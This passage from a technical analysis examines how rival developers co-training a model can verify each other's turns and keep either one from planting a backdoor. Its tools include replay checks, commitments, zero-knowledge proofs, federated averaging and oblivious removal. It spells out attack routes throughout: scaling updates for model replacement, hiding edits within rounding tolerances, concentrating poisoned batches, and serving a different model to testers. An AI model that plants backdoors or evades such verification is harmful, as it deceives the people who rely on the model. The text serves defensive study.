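Limiting the rank of the weight change has a similar weakness. In Evans and Tanner's single-layer analysis, changing the output for one input takes a weight change of rank 1, and changing it for ten inputs takes a rank of at most 10. A low-rank limit can therefore still allow a backdoor with a narrow trigger.

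*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that any cap or filter in federated learning that still lets the model learn must also let through a backdoor whose update is close enough to the honest ones. In the paper's tests, 20 participants trained a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, a single attacker succeeded nearly 100% of the time. With a cap, an attacker who scaled every update to the maximum permitted size still succeeded 90% of the time. A cap tight enough to stop a single attacker would have reduced accuracy so much that the model was no longer usable.

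Averaging also diluted the attacker's updates in that experiment. B's change would reach the model undiluted, so a cap of the same size would probably protect A less.

B could also concentrate its allowed change on a small share of the weights. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and the cap allows a typical change of 0.0001 in each. The total allowed change is 0.0001 × √10¹² = 100. If B used all of it on a million weights, each could change by 100/√10⁶ = 0.1, a thousand times the typical amount. A separate limit on every weight would prevent this, but small changes can still add up. Suppose 10,000 weights lead into one unit and each receives an input of size 1. If each weight changes by 0.0001 in the direction that raises the unit's output, the output rises by 1. Random changes of the same size would typically shift it by only 0.01.

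Fenaux and colleagues had more success combining two kinds of defence. Filters for unusual updates are best at stopping large planted changes, while a short round of fine-tuning on clean data is best at removing small ones. Three such combinations withstood every attack the team tried, even when the attacker knew the defence and saw all the honest updates in advance.

A and B can't easily copy this arrangement. The filters compare many updates and rely on most participants being honest, but A and B have only each other's updates. The clean fine-tuning also has to come after the update that might contain a backdoor, so whoever does it becomes the last mover.

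The parties could lower the cap towards the end of the run, so that a smaller clean-up turn follows each larger one. The results with falling learning rates suggest this could make planting harder, at least for an attacker who works only through the training data. But nobody has shown how small the final turn would have to be for a very large model. A cap also limits only the distance between two checkpoints, so B could stay within it while using data or direct edits it never disclosed.

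## Committed checkpoints and replay checks

To rule out undisclosed data and direct edits, A needs evidence of how B got from θ1 to θ2. B can supply it by publishing fingerprints of its checkpoints as it trains, so that it can't alter the checkpoints later, and then letting someone rerun the training between them (a replay check).

### Hashes and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and with a secure hash function, nobody can feasibly find two files that share one. A checkpoint is committed once its hash is published. If B publishes a checkpoint's hash on Monday and delivers the file on Friday, A can hash the file and learn whether B already had it on Monday.

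A Merkle tree lets B reveal one piece of a large file and prove that the piece belongs there. B cuts the file into pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. For four pieces with hashes h₁ to h₄,

root = H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) )

B publishes only the root. To reveal the third piece later, B sends it with h₄ and H(h₁, h₂), and A checks that they combine to give the published root. A two-terabyte file contains two million one-megabyte pieces, but the proof for any one piece needs only 21 hashes, less than a kilobyte in total. B could commit to its whole dataset this way and later reveal a single batch.

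Some verification systems put the roots on a blockchain so that everyone can see them. With only two rivals, it could be enough for B to sign each root and send it to A, and for A to sign a receipt.

A commitment proves that B had a particular file at a particular time and has not swapped it since, but not that honest training produced the file. If B planted a backdoor on Sunday and published the hash on Monday, the file that A receives on Friday will match the hash and contain the backdoor.

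### Replaying a turn

Replay supplies the missing part. For B's turn, it could go as follows:

1. A and B agree on the training program, its settings and the starting weights, and B commits to its data.
2. B trains, dividing its turn into 100 segments. It commits to the checkpoint at each end of every segment, including the optimizer's state, and to the order in which it used the data.
3. After B has committed to the whole turn, a random draw picks the segments to check.
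4. For each of these, B hands over the starting checkpoint and the data, and a checker runs the same training steps.
5. The checker compares the result with the checkpoint that B committed for the end of the segment.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measure the mismatch as

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

w is the starting checkpoint, w′ is the ending checkpoint the trainer committed, and ŵ is the ending checkpoint the checker reached. The value of e is 0 if the replay reproduces the segment exactly, and 1 if the trainer skipped the segment and committed the same checkpoint twice.

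The checker must draw the segments after B commits to its checkpoints, because B could otherwise train honestly in the chosen segments and cheat in the rest. Nguyen and colleagues suggest taking the random numbers from something that doesn't exist yet when the trainer commits, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain. They also warn that if the checker draws exactly ten segments and announces them gradually during the run, the trainer knows after the tenth that nobody will check what follows.

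Each segment must also start from the checkpoint where the previous one ended. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't yet require this, so a trainer could commit segments from one run and deliver the model from another. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by having the trainer commit to one continuous sequence of checkpoints. The first must match the agreed starting model, and the last must match the delivered one.

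### Why a sample is too little for the last turn

Suppose the checker replays 10 of the 100 segments. If B cheated in one segment, the chance of drawing it is 10%. If B cheated in ten, the chance of drawing at least one is

1 − (90/100 × 89/99 × … × 81/91) ≈ 67%

| Dishonest segments out of 100 | Caught with 10 replayed | Caught with 50 replayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 35% | 94% |
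| 10 | 67% | 99.9% |

Sampling works well against a trainer who cheats to save money, because saving a tenth of the computing bill means faking ten segments in every hundred. But a last mover who wants to plant a backdoor doesn't need to cheat often. The about four poisoned batches that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments would fit easily into one segment, and B could train honestly in the other 99. In Nguyen and colleagues' test runs, the chance of catching a single tampered segment would have been between 1.5% and 12%.

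A could insist on always replaying the last segment, because no later training would weaken a backdoor inserted there. B would then have a reason to insert one in the segment before it. To prevent this, A has to replay every segment from which a backdoor would survive to the end. Nobody yet knows how far back that goes. Zhan and colleagues' backdoors partly survived thousands of later training steps, so if A and B are cautious, each would replay the other's entire turn.

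A full replay takes as much computing as the turn itself, but it can take less time because the committed checkpoints let a checker replay many segments at once. With ten times B's hardware, A could replay three weeks of training in about two days. A short final turn would take less computing to check, since an hour of training takes only an hour to repeat on the same machines.

Even a perfect replay shows only that B ran the agreed program on the data it committed to. If that data contains 250 poisoned documents, the replay reproduces the backdoor and B passes the check. A therefore also has to know what is in the data.

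### Three current systems

*Training Witnesses* (September 2026) describes a system that checks a training run while it is under way. It is designed for cases where a malicious trainer controls the training script, data, memory and storage. For each update, the system records short summaries of the weights, the optimizer's state and the data, then uses a random draw computed from those records to determine whether to replay the update. Copying all the weights at every step would be too slow, so the system multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow random matrix and hashes the much smaller result. On a run with 2.02 billion weights, checking 1% of updates increased running time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

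The trainer runs the replays on its own computers, so an outsider doesn't need comparable hardware. A hash of the training procedure is enough to verify that the trainer followed it. Someone who has only the final model can check for undeclared training data, but checking a claim that the trainer left out a certain text also requires access to the data.

This convenience requires trusting the program that runs the checks. The security proof assumes that the program produces cryptographic evidence that it ran correctly. The fast version instead uses a deliberately scrambled program and assumes that the trainer can't forge or modify it. An AI agent running the model Kimi K3 spent eight hours trying to produce a false certificate and failed, but the system has not yet had a full professional security audit. B would own the machine that runs the program and would have weeks to study it.

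With a 1% check rate, the system caught insertions, removals and substitutions of training data almost every time at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning, but the researchers spread these changes evenly over the run. At that rate, a single false update has at most about a 1% chance of triggering an alarm, compared with about 4% for four false updates and 92% for 250. B would therefore want to concentrate its cheating in as few updates as possible, as with the segments.

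SciCheck, from November 2026, is meant for scientists who need to check one another's work. The trainer may use forbidden data, tamper with the gradients or skip part of the run, while the checker follows the rules. Before training, the trainer posts a "blueprint" that fixes the dataset, the architecture, the settings and the procedure. The checker trains its own reference model and later replays ten segments of the submitted run.

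The system rejected every run in which the trainer had flipped the signs of gradients or corrupted the training data, but it caught skipped work less reliably. When the trainer faked 10% of the run, between 31% and 47% of runs passed, depending on the type of model. At 30% faked, 2% to 4% passed, and at 50% none did. Only replay exposed the skipped work, because the trainer had filled the gaps with slightly altered copies of genuine records, which a statistical test of the reported gradients couldn't detect. The tests used models with at most about 500,000 weights, and Nguyen and colleagues did not build the public ledger that would hold the commitments.

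OVIG, from June 2026, addresses the case where a customer pays an outside firm to fine-tune a model. The customer publishes the starting model, the dataset, the seeds and the training procedure. A committee then replays a random sample of training intervals, and the firm loses a deposit if any of them fails the check. The design assumes that a majority of the committee is honest, that the rounding errors the check tolerates were measured honestly, and that the firm cheats only when cheating is profitable. It does not keep the data private during an audit. In every interval the researchers opened, the check caught all the shortcuts they tried, including dropped data, old gradients and undeclared lower precision.

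| | *Training Witnesses* | SciCheck (Nguyen and colleagues) | OVIG (Su and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 2.02 billion weights | About 500,000 weights | 4 billion weights, only partly trained |
| What the trainer discloses | A hash of the procedure, plus data for some checks | Data, settings and sampled checkpoints | Data, settings, seeds and sampled checkpoints |
| What the parties must trust | The checking program on the trainer's machine | The checker and the ledger | A committee majority and the measured tolerance |
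| Cost | Up to 19% more running time | 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining | 14.3% more computing with 5% of the run sampled |

The deposit in OVIG is meant to make up for the low chance of catching a cheat. In the paper's example with 5% sampling, it is about $493. The formula also includes what cheating is worth to the trainer, which could be enormous for rivals. With a 10% chance of detection and a 0.5% chance of rejecting an honest run, the deposit has to exceed about 9.5 times the value of the backdoor, ignoring B's payment and any saved computing costs. A backdoor worth $100 million to B would require a deposit of about $950 million. This calculation applies Su and colleagues' formula to a case they did not test.

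### Rounding errors and the room they leave

Honest replays don't always match exactly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A graphics processor (GPU) adds thousands of numbers at a time, and different models of GPU add them in different orders. Over many training steps, the discrepancies can grow.

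A checker therefore has to accept small mismatches, and B may be able to hide something inside them. In SciCheck, the tolerance for one type of image classifier ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, the committed result could be off by up to 84% of the distance the weights moved in the segment. In one test, the trainer faked the last 15 of 50 steps in a segment and still passed, with an error of 0.58 against a tolerance of 0.65.

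Su and colleagues set the tolerance more carefully. They ran honest training on ten kinds of GPU, recorded how much the gradients differed, and set the tolerance at three times the largest differences. They compared gradients because ordinary training operations, such as scaling down large updates, can make a deviation look small in the weights. A tolerance set on one dataset rejected at most 1.1% of honest intervals on another.

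They then tested whether a deliberate change could fit within the limit. An attacker who knew the limit added as much of a malicious gradient as it allowed, trying to switch a model's answers on 100 inputs where the right answer was barely ahead of the runner-up. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, the attack changed 86% of the answers with no check and none under OVIG's limit. An older kind of check, which measures only the overall distance between the weights, also stopped every attack when the checker compared results after each step, but stopped none when the checker compared them only once every 2,000 steps.

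These results are encouraging, but the attack didn't try to plant a hidden trigger. OVIG computes both gradients on an ordinary batch of training data and doesn't directly compare the weights. If B edited weights that play no part in processing ordinary inputs, such as those of Goldwasser and colleagues' signature checker, the gradients on that batch would barely change, so the edit might pass. Su and colleagues state that they cover only deviations visible in the gradients. Comparing the weights as well would narrow this gap. Both the hidden-trigger attack and the remedy are inferences from how the check works.

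B could also exploit the tolerance in every segment. Each replay starts from B's own committed checkpoint, so B gets the full allowance each time. If B pushed the weights by that amount in the same direction in all 100 segments, the total shift would be 100 times the allowance for one segment. Honest rounding errors of the same size in unrelated directions would add up to only about 10 times the allowance. A checker could look for this drift, but only by replaying many segments.

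Removing the tolerance would be better. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes one way to do this across different GPUs. The trainer computes at higher precision, rounds the results, and records each rounding decision that was nearly a tie. The checker copies those decisions and gets the same numbers. But the records are large, and in a comparison by Su and colleagues, this method needed over a thousand times as much storage as OVIG.

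A and B could avoid most of that by using identical machines and software that always adds numbers in the same order. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that this slowed the training of a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs by 1.6% to 8.2%. Exact replay gets much harder when developers split single matrix calculations across several GPUs, as they often do for very large models. Where it is possible, the checker only has to compare two hashes, and B can't hide anything in rounding differences.

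### Choosing the seed together

B can influence the model without breaking any rule that a replay would check. The seed determines how the program shuffles the data, among other things. If B chooses it, B can secretly run its turn with many seeds and commit to the run whose result it likes best, and every segment of that run will replay correctly.

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) make this objection to existing proofs of training in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*. They instead prove that the finished model is close to the mathematically best one, however the trainer reached it. This works for simple models whose loss is shaped like a single bowl, but a large neural network has no known best setting to compare with.

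The practical solution is for A and B to choose the seed jointly. Each picks a secret random number and sends the other a hash of it. Once both hashes have arrived, they reveal the numbers and hash them together to get the seed. As long as one of them picked at random, the seed is random. This resembles the joint coin-flipping that could protect the initial weights against tampering.

B must commit to its data, program and settings before it learns the seed, or it could try different datasets until one gave the result it wanted. B also can't be allowed to start over, since after an unlucky run it could blame a power cut and ask for a new seed. *Training Witnesses* handles this by registering one attempt for each random starting value and counting an abandoned run as a failure. A and B would probably want a gentler rule, such as resuming from the last committed checkpoint with the same seed.

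The training seed must also be separate from the random numbers that select segments for checking. B needs the training seed before it begins, but it must not learn which segments the checker will replay until it has committed to every segment.

### What a replay would reveal

A and B set up their deal so that neither would have to show its private code to the other, but replay undermines this. A checker needs B's training data to repeat B's steps, and someone has to look at that data to judge whether it is clean. If A replays 10 of 100 segments, it sees roughly a tenth of the data, but so small a sample gives little protection against a backdoor. A full replay of B's turn reveals all of B's data.

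B's training recipe may be as sensitive as its data. B may have spent years learning how to filter code, mix sources and adjust the learning rate. A needs those details to repeat the run, and could use them afterwards to train a competing model without B.

One compromise is to run the replay on a sealed machine. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes checks in environments with no outside network connection, using random samples of records that the trainer has committed to in advance. Small trusted components hash the files, compare the results and control what information leaves. For A and B, the machine could receive B's data and checkpoints and output only "match" or "no match". A and B would have to agree on who builds the machine, and each would want to inspect it for hidden channels.

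Even with a sealed replay, A can't tell whether the data is poisoned. The machine could run an agreed filter over the data, but the filter would have to detect examples designed to look harmless. If B hid 250 poisoned documents among a million, a random sample of 10,000 would contain at least one of them about 92% of the time. That helps only if the filter, or a person allowed to read the sample, can spot something wrong with a poisoned document.

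B could also use its private data early in its turn and finish on data that both companies can read. A could then replay and inspect all of that last part. For the earlier part, A would still have to rely on weaker checks or on the later training to wear away its effects. The companies might prefer to run this final stage together.

### Proving training without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof would, in principle, resolve much of this conflict. Without revealing the data, B could prove to A that it knows a dataset with the published root, and that running the agreed program on that dataset from θ1, with the agreed seed, gives θ2. A could verify the proof in a fraction of a second.

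The difficulty is the time needed to produce the proof. Kaizen, a system from 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image classifier. Later systems handle much larger models, but only when training is limited to a LoRA add-on. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one of them, VeriLoRA, takes 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 billion to 13 billion weights. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, and a laptop can verify the final proof of a full run in about 0.2 seconds.

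At a thousandfold slowdown, proving three weeks of training would take more than 57 years on the same hardware. Proving an hour would take about six weeks. A zero-knowledge proof might therefore be practical for a very short final turn, at least if B trained only an add-on. Nobody has shown that one is practical for full training of a model with a trillion weights.

Most of these proofs also describe a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU ran. GPUs train with rounded decimals, but proof systems use exact whole-number arithmetic, so they first convert the model's numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove the GPU's actual calculations by combining commitments made during training with independent recordings of the traffic between machines. In June 2026 they estimated that a working version was about 36 months away and would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of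 training.

The plan has thirteen open problems. The riskiest is producing such a proof for the backward half of a training step, which calculates the gradients, in a network with at least a million weights. The first design doesn't cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token, as the large Kimi models do. A and B would need both if they built their assistant the way Cursor built Composer 2.

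Some systems need less computation because they prove less. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses test inputs, and the trainer proves what score the model gets on them. The main calculations take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. This is useful to an auditor who isn't allowed to see the weights, but A already has θ2 and can run any test it likes. A good score on A's inputs also wouldn't rule out a trigger known only to B.

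A proof about the data could be more useful to A. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a developer first proves that a committed model came from a committed dataset. An auditor can later ask questions about the model and dataset, and the developer proves that the answers are correct. For example, A could ask how many of B's documents contain a certain command, but A would have to think of the right command to ask about.

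Zero-knowledge proofs don't necessarily protect the recipe either. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training hide the data and the model but usually not the procedure, because the public proof or the program that verifies it contains the procedure. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design would keep the model's architecture and training specification private. But A and B have already agreed on an architecture, and A would be unlikely to accept a specification it couldn't read.

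### Changes after the last commitment

Suppose A has replayed B's whole turn, inspected the data and found nothing wrong. These checks cover only the file θ2, and the customers may never use that exact file. Developers often compress a finished model before running it, for instance by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Compression changes nearly every weight a little and produces a new file with a new hash. If B compresses the model, B is again the last mover.

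This step is much easier to check than training. If the method follows a fixed rule, A can repeat the compression of θ2 and compare hashes, which takes little computation and no private data. Some methods use sample text to decide how to round each weight, so the parties would also have to agree on that text. A should also repeat its own tests on the compressed model, since behaviour too weak to appear in θ2 could in principle become stronger after rounding.

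Someone then has to load the right file. If A runs the assistant on its own servers, it can hash the file first and refuse to start if the hash doesn't match. If B runs it for both companies, A sees only the answers, so it can't check the file. Xia and colleagues note that a provider can quietly serve a smaller or more heavily compressed model than the one it advertises. B could also serve the approved model to A's testers and a different one to A's customers.

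Proofs for individual answers are more advanced than proofs of training. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed almost 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed one passage of 2,048 tokens. According to a company blog post that Xia and colleagues cite, by November 2026 a system called Attestable could do this at 53 tokens per second on a single GPU for Gemma 4 31B, which has about 31 billion weights. At that speed, B could attach a proof to many of its answers.

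The proof has to cover the input as well as the weights. B's servers could add a hidden instruction to a customer's request before passing it to the model. The approved weights would still produce the answer, so a proof about the weights alone would be correct. A would need to compare the input named in the proof with the request its customer sent.

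## Finishing the run together

A replay check tests each turn after one company has completed it alone. A and B could instead finish the run together, so that neither makes the final change alone. They could train at the same time and average the results, or both run the same last stage on data that each can inspect. Cryptographers also have a procedure in which people take turns but the last person gains nothing useful by going last.

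### Averaging parallel updates

In federated averaging, the usual method of federated learning, all participants start a round from the same weights θ. Each trains its own copy on its own data and sends back an update u, which is the difference between its copy and θ. A server combines the updates:

new θ = θ + (s/n) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₘ)

Here n is the total number of participants, m is the number who take part in this round, and s sets the size of the step. If A and B are the only participants and count equally, the rule becomes

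new θ = θ + ½(u_A + u_B)

The companies don't need a server, since each can compute this sum itself and compare the hash of its result with the others'. No company has the last turn, but each still sends an update without showing how it was made.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that a single participant could use such an update to replace the joint model with one of its own, an attack they called model replacement. Averaging normally dilutes a backdoor. To prevent this, the attacker trains a backdoored model X and multiplies its update before sending it:

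u = (n/s) × (X − θ)

The averaging step then divides by the same factor. Late in training, the other participants' updates mostly cancel out, so the new joint model is almost exactly X.

In one test, 100 participants trained an image classifier, with ten taking part in each round. The attacker joined a single round and multiplied its update by 100. Immediately afterwards, the joint model labelled nearly all cars with a chosen feature, such as a racing stripe, as birds, but its accuracy on ordinary images didn't suffer. This backdoor weakened gradually as the others kept training. An attacker who poisoned its own data but didn't multiply its update failed to plant the backdoor in one round.

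An update 100 times the expected size is easy to notice, so Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tested an attacker who added a penalty to the training loss for anything the server's detector would flag as unusual. These updates got past fairly sophisticated detectors. B would find it easier to avoid suspicion, since with two participants the factor is only 2, and B could plausibly say its update is larger than A's because it has more data.

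Newer defences do better, but they need more participants. Fenaux and colleagues combined clean fine-tuning with filters that work by comparing many updates, but A can compare B's update only with its own. Some systems take the median of the updates instead of the average, so that one extreme value has little effect. This doesn't help with only two participants, because the median of two numbers is the same as their average.

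Federated systems often use secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates, because a single update can leak information about someone's data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that the protocol also stops the server from spotting a malicious update or tracing it to its sender. Secure aggregation would give A and B no privacy from each other, because either could subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's.

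### Committing before revealing

Parallel training has a last mover again if B sees A's update before sending its own. Suppose one weight is now 10, A's update would raise it by 2, and B wants it to end at 9. B sends −4, and the average gives

10 + ½(2 − 4) = 9

B can do the same for every weight, so B can set the whole joint model as it likes and keep only as much of A's training as it chooses.

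To prevent this, A and B can commit to their updates by exchanging hashes of them first, much as they would to draw a joint seed. B then has to choose its update without knowing u_A. If it guesses that A's update is 0, it sends −2, and the weight stays at 10 instead of falling to 9. The resulting error is half the error in B's guess, so it shrinks towards the end of training, when honest updates are small.

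Commitment also removes an advantage B had as the last mover. When B trained last, it could run A's likely tests on θ2 and send only a version that passed. With committed updates, B can't test the real average until it is too late to change anything, though it can still test an estimate based on A's earlier updates.

B could refuse to reveal its update after seeing A's, which is a general problem for protocols of this kind. Commitment also doesn't remove a backdoor from B's update. If B's hidden change lies in directions that A's training hardly touches, averaging halves it, and B can double it beforehand without knowing anything about u_A. A can do the same. Averaging committed updates therefore makes the two companies' positions nearly equal by giving both the chance to plant a backdoor in the final round. This argument is derived from the averaging rule, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues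 did not test a two-company case.

### A final stage that everyone runs

The companies can remove the last mover's advantage by ending with a training stage that uses no private material. They agree on a public dataset, a training program and its settings, and they draw a random seed together. A and B then each run the whole stage on their own machines, starting from θ2, and compare hashes of the resulting model file. If the hashes match, that file is the joint model.

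A doesn't have to trust B's work in this stage, because A does the same work itself. A can check the whole stage because repeating it reveals nothing secret, whereas it might have to settle for checking a sample when replaying B's private turn. However, both companies have to pay for the whole stage, and their machines have to round numbers in the same way.

If the hashes differ, A and B can look for the point where their runs diverged. They compare the middle checkpoint, then the middle one of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. With 1,000 saved checkpoints, ten comparisons are enough. They can then ask any outsider with a suitable machine to repeat the segment between the last matching checkpoint and the first differing one, and see whose result is right.

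*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) tests a related idea for customers who can't train a model themselves and hire several cloud providers. One provider does the whole run in short pieces. For some randomly chosen pieces, the customer sends the same starting weights and instructions to the other providers and compares the results.

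The providers in these tests used different seeds, so even honest providers returned different models. The customer therefore compares how the models behave. For each reference input, a program hides random parts, records how the model's answers change, and summarises the pattern as a list of numbers. Models from honest providers have similar lists. The program finds the tightest cluster of distances between models and checks whether the main provider's model belongs to it.

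In the main experiment, eight of 16 simulated providers were honest and the other eight each planted a different backdoor in an image classifier. Jia and colleagues ran this 15 times with different settings. The method was right about 239 of the 240 providers (99.6%) and wrongly flagged one honest provider. In a smaller test with a language model that sorted news articles, it was right about all five providers.

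Comparing the weights directly was less reliable than comparing the models' behaviour. A malicious provider that trained with a low learning rate stayed so close to the starting weights that its model could pass for an honest provider's. The behavioural comparison still detected it, and also worked when attackers knew the reference inputs and trained their models to imitate a clean one on them.

The extra cost is easy to calculate. If the customer repeats m pieces of k steps each and uses n providers in total, it pays for

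m × k × (n − 1)

additional training steps, plus the comparisons. One of the runs had 45 pieces of 2,000 steps. Repeating five of them on two additional providers would add 20,000 steps, or 22%. But the chance of checking a particular piece would be only 5 in 45, about 11%. Repeating every piece on both would triple the training bill.

Jia and colleagues' method needs at least three providers, two of them honest, and with only three, each has to repeat the job several times. The main version also assumes that dishonest providers don't work together. Two rivals can't form a majority, but they don't need one because they share a seed, so they should get identical files, and an outsider can settle a dispute. Identical files also remove the need to compare how the models behave, a test that so far works only for models that sort inputs into classes.

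### When to draw the seed

B must deliver θ2 before anyone knows the seed for the final stage. If B knew the public data, the program and the seed, it could run the exact final stage in advance, see what was left of its backdoor, and adjust θ2 until enough survived. It could even prepare dormant behaviour that the final stage would switch on, of the kind Gloaguen and colleagues studied.

The seed also matters because whoever controls it controls the order of the training data. Jia and colleagues note that earlier researchers planted backdoors by changing only the order of clean data. Finding a harmful order by trying random seeds, however, would probably be much harder than constructing one.

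The parties should also draw the final stage's data at random from a larger public pool after they have committed to θ2. If B had placed 250 poisoned documents in a pool of a million, a final stage of 10,000 documents would contain 2.5 of them on average. That is well below the 20 or so examples that Souly and colleagues needed even in their most efficient fine-tuning attack. B could place more, but A can read the whole pool and would be more likely to notice them. These precautions are inferences from the earlier experiments, since no one has tested a final stage like this between rivals.

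### What the shared stage leaves in place

A jointly run stage prevents new insertions, but θ2 may already contain old ones. In the experiments by Jia and colleagues, honest providers passed the check even when they had started from a backdoored model. This result is correct because they had done their own piece of training faithfully. A therefore can't tell from two matching hashes what B put into θ2.

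The final public stage might weaken an old backdoor, but some of it could well survive, as it did in Zhan and colleagues' experiment. A longer stage would probably remove more of the backdoor, but it would also cost both companies more and make the model forget more of what it learned from their private code. If the stage had to be long enough to erase everything suspicious, there would be little reason to train on private data at all.

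### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan helped prove in 2022 that a backdoor can be undetectable, and later looked for ways to remove such backdoors. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their starting point is a trick from the 1980s for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find 37 + 58, the user picks a random number, say 81, and makes three calls:

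- 37 + 81 gives 18
- 58 − 81 gives 77
- 18 + 77 gives 95

The random number cancels out, so the answer is right if all three calls are right, which happens at least 55% of the time. The user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly correct. The user never enters 37 and 58 together, so an error at that input doesn't affect the result.

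The same approach can protect a model that predicts a number, if the true answer is a nearly linear function of the inputs. Suppose an attacker has corrupted the model's answer at one input x\*. The defender picks two random inputs on a line through x\*, 2 and 3 units away in the same direction. If the model's answers there are 14 and 16, the line rises by 2 per unit, so the answer at x\* should be 10. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the estimates. Each chosen input, taken alone, must have the same distribution as ordinary inputs, because the model is accurate on most of those and the attacker can't have corrupted many of them.

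Here the defender looks far from x\*, unlike in the defence that averages answers over noisy copies of an input. Those copies all lie close to x\*, so an attacker who knows which input it wants to control can corrupt the whole neighbourhood.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for three kinds of function:

| True function | What the defender gets | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no rules built from a few strong patterns, such as shallow decision trees | A complete clean model | Some correctly labelled examples |
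| Nearly linear | One clean answer at a time | Very accurate answers on most inputs |
| Nearly polynomial | One clean answer at a time | Still more accurate answers on most inputs |

For the yes-or-no rules, the argument is that an accurate model must contain every strong pattern of the true rule, whatever else an attacker has added. The defender can therefore use the suspect model to find the patterns, then estimate their strengths from fresh examples. The finished model is practically the same whether or not there was a backdoor, which is how Goldwasser and colleagues define success.

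The savings can be large. The number of examples needed to learn a linear function from scratch grows with the number of inputs, while the basic repair method needs no examples and a number of queries that doesn't depend on the number of inputs. But small errors grow when the defender extends the line to x\*. With 1,000 inputs, the defender needs a model that is normally within 0.00005 of the truth to get an answer within 1 of it. For a quadratic function of 1,000 inputs, errors can grow by a factor of around 16 million, ignoring constants.

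The proofs assume only one thing about the suspect model, that it is accurate on average, and the defender can check this with a few random examples. They also assume that the true function belongs to the right family and that inputs are spread evenly over a known range. If either of these assumptions is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe work from the same year by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, who treat the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender and likewise find that defence is possible in some cases but not others.

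A coding assistant falls outside all three families. The repair methods need a way to replace one request with several random ones whose answers determine the answer to the first. This can be done for sums and straight lines, but nobody knows how to do it for a request to write a login page. Requests for code also aren't evenly distributed over any set of inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day help with real systems.

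### Parameter ceremonies

Some of the most efficient zero-knowledge proofs need public parameters generated from a secret number, usually written τ. Anyone who knows τ can forge proofs, which in the cryptocurrency Zcash would mean creating money out of nothing. The parameters therefore have to be generated without anyone knowing τ.

They achieve this by taking turns, in what the field calls a ceremony. The parameters are a list of numbers

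g^τ, g^(τ²), g^(τ³), …

where g is a fixed public number in a system of arithmetic that makes raising to a power easy and recovering the exponent infeasible. Each participant multiplies a secret of its own into τ by raising the first number to that secret, the second to its square, and so on. It then deletes the secret.

For example, suppose A, B and a third company C take turns, using g = 2 and keeping only remainders after division by 23. The powers of 2 then repeat every 11 steps, so only an exponent's remainder after division by 11 matters. The list has two entries.

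| Turn | Secret added | Published pair | Combined secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 2, 2 | 1 |
| A | 3 | 8, 6 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 16, 9 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 18, 8 | 6 |

When B contributes its 5, for instance, the combined secret becomes 3 × 5 = 15, which is 4 after subtracting 11. The final value of τ is 6. With numbers this small, anyone can find τ by trying ten exponents, but real ceremonies have far too many possible exponents to try.

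Suppose B and C are dishonest and share their secrets. They know that 5 × 7 = 35, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11, so τ is twice A's secret modulo 11. A could have picked any number from 1 to 10, and each would give a different τ, so B and C know nothing about τ even though they both moved after A. They could work it out only if A had saved its secret and given it to them.

C might try to cheat by throwing away the pair it received and starting again from 2 with its own secret. It would publish 13 and 9, a well-formed pair, and know that τ = 7. To rule this out, every contribution comes with a proof. According to *SoK*, a survey of these ceremonies by Wang, Cohney and Bonneau, the participant has to prove that it knows the secret it added, that the list still has the right structure, and that it hasn't used 0, which would erase everyone else's contribution. A checker also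 compares each list with the one before. C's attempt fails because 16 raised to the power 7 leaves 18, not 13.

The checker does this without learning the secret. It uses a pairing, an operation on certain elliptic curves that can confirm that one hidden exponent is the product of two others. To prove that it knows its secret, C hashes its public contribution to get an unpredictable element R, then publishes R raised to that secret. The checker uses the pairing to confirm that C used the same secret to update the list.

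### Closing with a public random value

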